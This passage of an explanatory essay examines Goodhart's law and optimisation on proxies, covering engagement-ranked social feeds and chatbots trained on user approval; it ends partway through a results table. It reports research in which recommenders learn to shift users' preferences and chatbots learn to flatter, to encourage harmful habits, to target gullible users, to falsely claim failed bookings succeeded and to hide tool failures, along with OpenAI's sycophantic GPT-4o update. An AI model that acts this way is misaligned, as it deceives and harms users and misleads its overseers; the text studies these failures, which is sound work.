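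### How far can a good correlation be trusted?

Hibbard's proposal is attractive because smiles and happiness usually occur together. Goodhart's law is the standard warning against relying on such a correlation. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

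Taken literally, that is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treated a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error:

measure = goal + error

When you choose only the options with the highest measure, the effect on the goal depends mostly on how often the measure's error takes extreme values. Errors in measuring people's height follow something like a bell curve, and an error ten times the usual size practically never happens. Other quantities, such as wealth, have *heavy tails*, meaning a few values are enormously larger than the rest.

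When the goal and the error follow bell curves, pursuing the measure is usually harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that raising the measure keeps raising the goal if the goal varies more than the error, even when the two are related. Suppose happiness has a variance of 4 and the error, unrelated to happiness, has a variance of 1. Raising the smile score by 10 points then raises happiness by about 8 on average. Among the very highest scores, the score is no longer a good measure, in the sense that it hardly helps to tell a happy person from a slightly happier one, but everybody is still better off. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

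Real reward models often do worse than this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes essentially the same calculation and observes that if independent noise of this kind were the only fault, the true score would always rise along with the measured one. In the experiments, the true score rose and then fell, so the noise can't have been the only fault. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same rise and fall as common, and adds that stopping early avoids some of the fall but can give up part of the rise.

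Heavy-tailed errors are one explanation. If errors can be enormous and the goal can't, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the error is unrelated to the goal, stricter selection at first improves the goal and then worsens it, until the result is no better than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

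Doing no better than choosing at random is disappointing, but the result can be much worse when the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average error is zero at every level of the goal, yet pursuing the measure makes the goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a similar but milder case, in which the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0. With suitable settings, requiring the measure to exceed 10 lowers the goal's average to about 0.01.

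Manipulation is likely to be closer to this case than to random noise. The policies whose smiles most overstate people's happiness, such as drugging them or fixing their faces in a smile, are also among the worst for them. A machine that searches for high scores will favour these policies because the error is so large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them. They tested 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated how easily tastes drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. This gap is less dramatic than it looks, because their formula awards up to 100,000 points for a single recommendation that matches the user's taste perfectly. A near miss earns far less, so the formula itself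 produces extreme scores. They describe the simulation as suggestive, which seems about right.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines how far a system can safely move from the behaviour in which people observed a correlation between the measure and the goal. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the measure is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, but everybody else waited indefinitely, and the penalty for journey times became about 25 times as large as before training. Maximising the measure served the goal worse than leaving the cars' behaviour unchanged. The same thing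 happened to some degree in all five test settings, which included a simulated pandemic and insulin doses for diabetics.

They also proved a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the measure and the goal under the old behaviour. Then

gain in the goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in the measure − √(1 − r²) × distance)

with both gains in standard deviations. The distance is the square root of a quantity called the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If a new policy raises smiles by 0.4 at a distance of 0.5, happiness must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. If a bolder policy raises smiles by 1 at a distance of 2, the formula gives −0.25. Happiness may still have risen, but it may also have fallen.

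The guarantee is weak for faces. If a happiness detector did no better than the correlation of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found, the formula would guarantee a gain in happiness only when the gain in smiles exceeded 95% of the distance. The gain in smiles can never be more than the distance, so hardly any policy would qualify.

The guarantee also covers only things that the old policy did at least occasionally. Human drivers sometimes stop on a slip road, though hardly ever for long. Doctors, friends and comedians do not cheer others up by fixing other people's faces in a permanent smile, so the guarantee would not apply to a machine that did this, however closely smiles and happiness had been correlated before.

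## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by reactions?

Billions of people already use social media feeds that decide what to show them by predicting how they will react. Critics say that ranking by reactions selects posts that provoke people, whether or not they are glad to have seen them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the more serious accusation that a feed can learn to change its users so that they react more. Studies of real platforms support the first claim, while the evidence for Russell's comes mainly from simulations.

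### How a feed scores a post

On a platform like X (formerly Twitter), about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, and ranks them. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to keep using the service, but that goal alone doesn't determine which of two posts should come first. Companies therefore rank mainly by *engagement*, meaning measured use of the service, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

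For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to react in each possible way. The ranking program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The probabilities in the table below are invented, but Facebook has used all of the weights. The "early" score counts a like as 1, any emoji reaction as 5 and a comment as 15. The "late" score counts a "love" reaction as 2 and an "angry" one as 0, and keeps the other weights the same.

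| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% (love) | 0.5% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| An insulting political post | 4% | 4% (angry) | 1% | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the early weights rank the insult first. The later weights reverse the order with the same predictions. A feed can therefore predict reactions perfectly and still serve people badly, because someone at the company has to decide how much each reaction counts.

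### Facebook's five points for anger

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. People were posting and talking to each other less, and the company wanted to reverse the decline. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported from internal documents, in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, that from 2017 Facebook's formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes. In public, the company said reactions would count only slightly more than likes, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️’s above your ?’s* (2017).

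Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. That is sensible, but a strong impression can be a bad one. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, even encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although those clicks led the formula to show them more of it.

One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Managers had a mixed record of responding to such concerns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

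In 2018 Facebook changed its feed ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments, replies and reshared posts that started discussions. A comment could count for as much as 30 likes. A spokesperson said the aim was to favour conversations between family and friends. But people also comment when they argue, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the change gave divisive political posts a further advantage.

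Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and to one and a half times in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero and raised love and sad to twice that of a like. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were no less active on the site.

If that finding is right, the company had been rewarding anger and gaining nothing from it. However, the finding comes from internal documents without published figures, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole effect. Overall activity might not have suffered because angry clicks were a small part of it. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have added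 up to only about 3% of the points from likes, but they mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts.

The formula also had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough to bury an ordinary post but left the most extreme ones with half a billion points. Heavy tails like these make a measure dangerous to maximise, and here they also made the safeguard ineffective against the highest-scoring posts.

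### What people said they wanted

The documents don't show whether users minded. Perhaps people who enjoy political fights follow quarrelsome accounts, and the feed gives them what they want. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents got more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but this was a correlation, and the study could not measure how much the platforms' algorithms had contributed.

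Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the algorithm's choices from the users'. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have put at the top of the feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

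The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The tweets it chose were also more hostile to readers' political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers thinking worse of those opponents (by 0.17).

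Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and people wanted them less than the most recent ones. The algorithm's choices also made readers feel a little happier (by 0.12), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. This ranking might have earned more reward than the chronological one for a machine rewarded only for smiles, whereas Hibbard's machine would have lost reward for the unhappiness.

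Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person said they wanted, and kept the top ten. This imaginary feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, and it made people happier. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's considered wishes may be a better guide to what is good for them than their clicks, but following those wishes won't necessarily make them fairer to others.

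The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey, unlike in normal use. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to them. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own. This second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans, and it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

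Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they were less selective about what they replied to, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values. X's formula can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts to argue with, reply to those too, and so on. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of its engagement events. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing.

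Such a feed manipulates people if it gets their reactions by bypassing their judgement. The study by Milli and colleagues shows that people's reactions are a poor guide to what they want from political posts. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, not whether they regretted reacting. Someone who keeps replying to posts she would rather not see may be acting against her own judgement, like the player who means to stop at ten and is still playing at one, or she may dislike the posts and still think them worth answering.

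### Could a feed learn to change its users?

A formula that scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get now does not reward the post's later effects on the reader. Russell's argument concerns recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reactions over a long period. As Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, such a system might choose a post partly for its long-term influence on the user's interests and beliefs. If some interests are easier to serve than others, the system has a control incentive over the user's interests, meaning that changing them can earn it more reactions.

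Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a standard learning algorithm would act on this incentive. The recommender recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. The simulation also assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

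The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, few of which got clicks. Once these posts had hardened the user's views, it went back to left-wing posts. It exploited the same effect with right-wing users, but not with the centrist.

Rough arithmetic shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose that showing eight right-wing posts raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 40% to 75% (the eight is invented). Out of 30 posts, those eight get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing 30 left-wing posts instead gets 12.

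The simulation shows that a learning algorithm can discover this strategy without anyone suggesting it. It can't show that the strategy would work on people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users. They based it on studies in which exposure to the other side made people more partisan. But in an earlier experiment on Facebook, people who subscribed to news outlets they disagreed with became slightly less hostile to their opponents. If real users respond like that, a recommender that tried this strategy would mostly lose clicks.

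Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a different kind of influence, in which users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with some tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. One recommender considered only the next choice, and another planned for the whole session. The table scores users' choices by their tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

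| Tastes used for scoring | Looks one step ahead | Plans for the session | Plans, and is rewarded on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planner did best on the usual measure, which judges recommendations by users' tastes at the time. But it did so by pushing users towards one set of tastes, and judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far, so a system can shift people's tastes without planning to. Rewarding the planner on all three scores prevented most of this effect but reduced engagement by about 30%.

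Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real settings may differ. They write that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a good definition of when a recommender exploits its influence on what users want. It does so if the same recommender, trained in a world where its recommendations had no such influence, would recommend something different in at least one situation. Researchers can switch off that influence in a simulation but not with real people, and no published experiment on a deployed feed has made a convincing substitute for the comparison. Facebook and YouTube have both worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, so the necessary technology exists, but nobody has shown that a deployed feed learned to change its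 users because that brought more reactions.

A feed could change people's tastes even without an algorithm that plans ahead. Companies test new versions of a feed on some of their users and often keep the version that brings more people back. If one version changed people's tastes in a way that made them return more often, it would win the test, and the engineers might never find out why. This effect would depend on how long the test ran, not on how far ahead the ranking formula optimized.

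### What happened when researchers changed the feed

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing people's feeds would change their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, they gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that put the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. After three months, their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party had barely changed. Related experiments with Meta, which owns both platforms, limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. These also found no effect on polarisation.

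This is the best evidence against the more alarming accounts of what feeds do to people. It rules out a large effect that fades within three months of switching off the algorithm, but not a lasting one, because the participants had used the ranked feed before the experiment.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched in the other direction showed no comparable change.

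A likely reason for the difference is that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they leave it. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Part of the difference may also come from the kind of people who use each feed, because those who switched the algorithm on had been using a different feed before the experiment from those who switched it off.

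Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

The experiment shows that a deployed feed can change what people think, which weakens the reassurance from 2020, but it doesn't confirm Russell's claim. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and people became somewhat more conservative, which could happen even if the algorithm were optimized only for the next click. Nothing in the study suggests that the new opinions made people react more, or that the algorithm had learned to change opinions in order to get more reactions.

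In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people less of this material narrowed the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one by about two points on a 100-point scale. Liking and sharing did not fall.

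In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test around the 2024 election. For up to six months, a browser extension rearranged people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds using one of five alternative rankings. Some promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and one added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. The analysis covered 9,386 people.

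On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points, roughly undoing two and a half years of the long-term American trend. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping people on X, so a more civil feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without clearly worsening users' experiences. The effects were small, and only three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to study changed significantly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones,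 so the study may underestimate what a platform could achieve by changing its own ranking.

### Publishers learn from the ranking too

Merrill and Oremus point out that any publisher or politician who wanted a large audience on Facebook would eventually realise that some kinds of post worked better than others. Facebook's own research in 2019 described political figures as "weaponizing" the angry reaction. Others exploited the ranking formula more crudely, by commenting with a single full stop to push posts up the feed. Until 2020, such a comment could count for as much as 15 likes.

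The optimiser therefore includes the publishers as well as the ranking algorithm. Suppose a newspaper tries 20 styles of headline and keeps the one that spreads furthest, and the feed then picks the most provocative stories from a thousand newspapers doing the same. Together they search far more possibilities than the algorithm could alone. Editors can also plan ahead and work out what makes readers angry. If they find that frightened readers come back more often, they can set out to frighten them, and the algorithm will reward them for it even if it predicts only the next click.

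Most experiments on feeds don't capture how ranking changes what people write, because they change what a few thousand people see while everyone else goes on writing for the old ranking. Even the chronological feeds in these studies contained posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison may therefore understate how much the algorithm has increased anger on Twitter. Stray and colleagues expect this influence on writers to help if a platform adopts a better ranking for everybody, since journalists and politicians would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. They would also have a reason to find out which other posts the new classifier wrongly labels as constructive.

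## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' approval?

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that people have already written, a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on users' approval changes what it tells them. The clearest evidence that this can produce manipulation comes from experiments with simulated users. Studies of real people have found, less dramatically, that they often approve of answers that mislead them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become overly agreeable.

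### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the model behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a network trained on a large amount of text, and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company chooses the weight of each signal.

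A user's explicit judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, is an *approval signal*. Its effect depends on the other signals used in training and on their relative weight. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company's other signals score an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.67 and the flattering one 0.62. If it makes up 50%, they score 0.65 and 0.70. The scores are equal at 40%, so a company that raises the weight of approval from 35% to 45% will start rewarding flattery over honesty without having decided to.

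A company can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, rather than for earning good ratings. Chai Research runs an app where millions of users chat with bots designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on the app's records to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% without retraining the chatbot itself.

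They also compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

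The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, so conversation length is a rather poor proxy even for what the company wanted. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves, and they did not measure anything that could distinguish enjoyment from a habit the user regrets. Asking users would not have helped much, because 84% of the ratings on the app were already the maximum four stars.

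This was also a weak form of optimisation. Choosing among eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 6.9%, but it doubled the computation required, so the team stayed with four. Retraining the chatbot on the same reward would have removed that limit, and the team identified this as the next step.

### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a user may have told it her age, job and worries before she rates its answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a chatbot would learn to do with that information. They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing a worsening chatbot to real people would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

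The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants encouragement for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, or put the user off booking |
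| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO can use feedback on a single answer, while ordinary RLHF needs two answers to the same question, so KTO suits the single clicks that companies collect. They repeated the process with new users until the ratings stopped rising. An earlier version of the experiment used expert iteration, which only imitates the best conversations, and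 gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep the inventory looking right. In the booking conversations, the chatbot learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when the tool had failed. Users could not see the failure, like the user in the example from Lang and colleagues who saw only a log.

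The reward favoured these answers because the researchers had set up the simulated users to approve of them. In the advice setting, a user who took the harmful step went on to have a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment can't show how often real people reward bad advice, but it does show that safety training gave little protection when simulated users rewarded it. Under KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the chatbot's answers, so the harmful answers must have been rare at first, and repeated rounds of training were enough to make them normal.

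### Two users in a hundred

Most people with a gambling problem would not approve of a therapist telling them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. A minority, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and preferred good advice.

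Even when only 2% of users belonged to the minority, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This policy gets the most reward when a system can tell trusting users from others.

The chatbot might have relied on the word "gullible" to identify which users to target, so the researchers tried other clues. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. Users who approved of harmful encouragement had a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, and the others had something blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suspect that describing users as gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved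 harmfully with 75% of the users who would reward it and with 20% of those who would not.

The 20% matter because they wanted good advice and got bad advice. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting in a different training set-up and contrasted it with training in which users' goals stay hidden, as they usually do when developers train chatbots to be empathetic. Theory predicts that a model that can't tell its users apart will settle on an average of what they reward. Withholding personal information from a chatbot might therefore stop it from singling out vulnerable people while giving everyone some of the flattery.

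Williams and colleagues found the effect in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, though all three are small next to the models behind commercial chatbots. The researchers also pointed to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others that used real people as evaluators. In that study, RLHF taught models to mislead people into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions, though the stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations.

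Nearly all of this happened over one or two turns of conversation. The researchers tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. We can learn little from the experiment about slower kinds of influence, such as gradually changing what somebody wants.

### Why the remedies disappointed

Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, more safety training, by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round, up to three quarters of the training data. The therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful habits nearly as much as before, but it scored better on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

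The researchers had more success using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training, regardless of what the user had thought of them. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still learned bad behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

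In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is arguably worse than the original lie, because users would have discovered the lie at the airport but would never learn that the booking tool was broken. The filter model let many of these conversations through, even though its input showed the tool's failure and its instructions defined hiding an error as a form of deception.

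Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed most of the damage. Even chatbots that had learned to exploit every user often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice, training made no difference to the scores. The test questions gave no information about who was asking, so they lacked the clues that triggered the behaviour.

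Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim. Written reasoning does not always match the process that produces an answer, so it can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anybody. Intent makes no difference under the working definition of manipulation, since the pharmacist would have been misled either way.

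### Writing for an audience

The purpose of advertising and political campaigning is to persuade, so one might expect training on approval to do more damage there. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who compared two texts at a time and chose one. The simplest form of training taught the model to imitate the text that most readers preferred. A second form, text feedback, also taught it to predict the readers' reasons.

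El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content in texts about products, candidates and stories that the models had not trained on. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The first column of numbers shows how far above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

| Model and task | Gain in wins | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
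|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the kinds of harm El and Zou looked for, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is in the first row of the table, but nearly all of Qwen's posts were still free of disinformation after training.

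In one of the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate with both methods, so their added appeal must have come from something other than made-up claims. In the other, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won any more often. Overall, training on approval seems to have made these models more dishonest, but not in proportion to how much approval the dishonesty gained them.

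El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the simulated customers' preferences were reasonably close to real people's in that case. This does not show that people were choosing the misleading descriptions, which made up less than 3% of the total.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

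OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The same thing happens in the invented example above when the weight on approval passes 40%.

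OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small number of users had tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight and released the model.

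The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had partly trained the model to win thumbs-ups, and then used thumbs-ups to help check it. Such a trial can catch a model that annoys people, but a sycophantic model should do well in it. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on users' approval.

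OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best real case of approval training going wrong, but it was an accident rather than an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures. Withdrawing the whole update at once solved the problem but didn't show how much of it was caused by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also said that the chatbot's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

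OpenAI still planned to learn from users' feedback. It pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users see through after a day or two, but not with flattery they never notice. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block one.

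### Do people approve of answers that mislead them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person describing a conflict was in the wrong. In every quarrel used, the readers had blamed the narrator. Each participant saw a reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse what the user had done or to condemn it.

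The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, repeated (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
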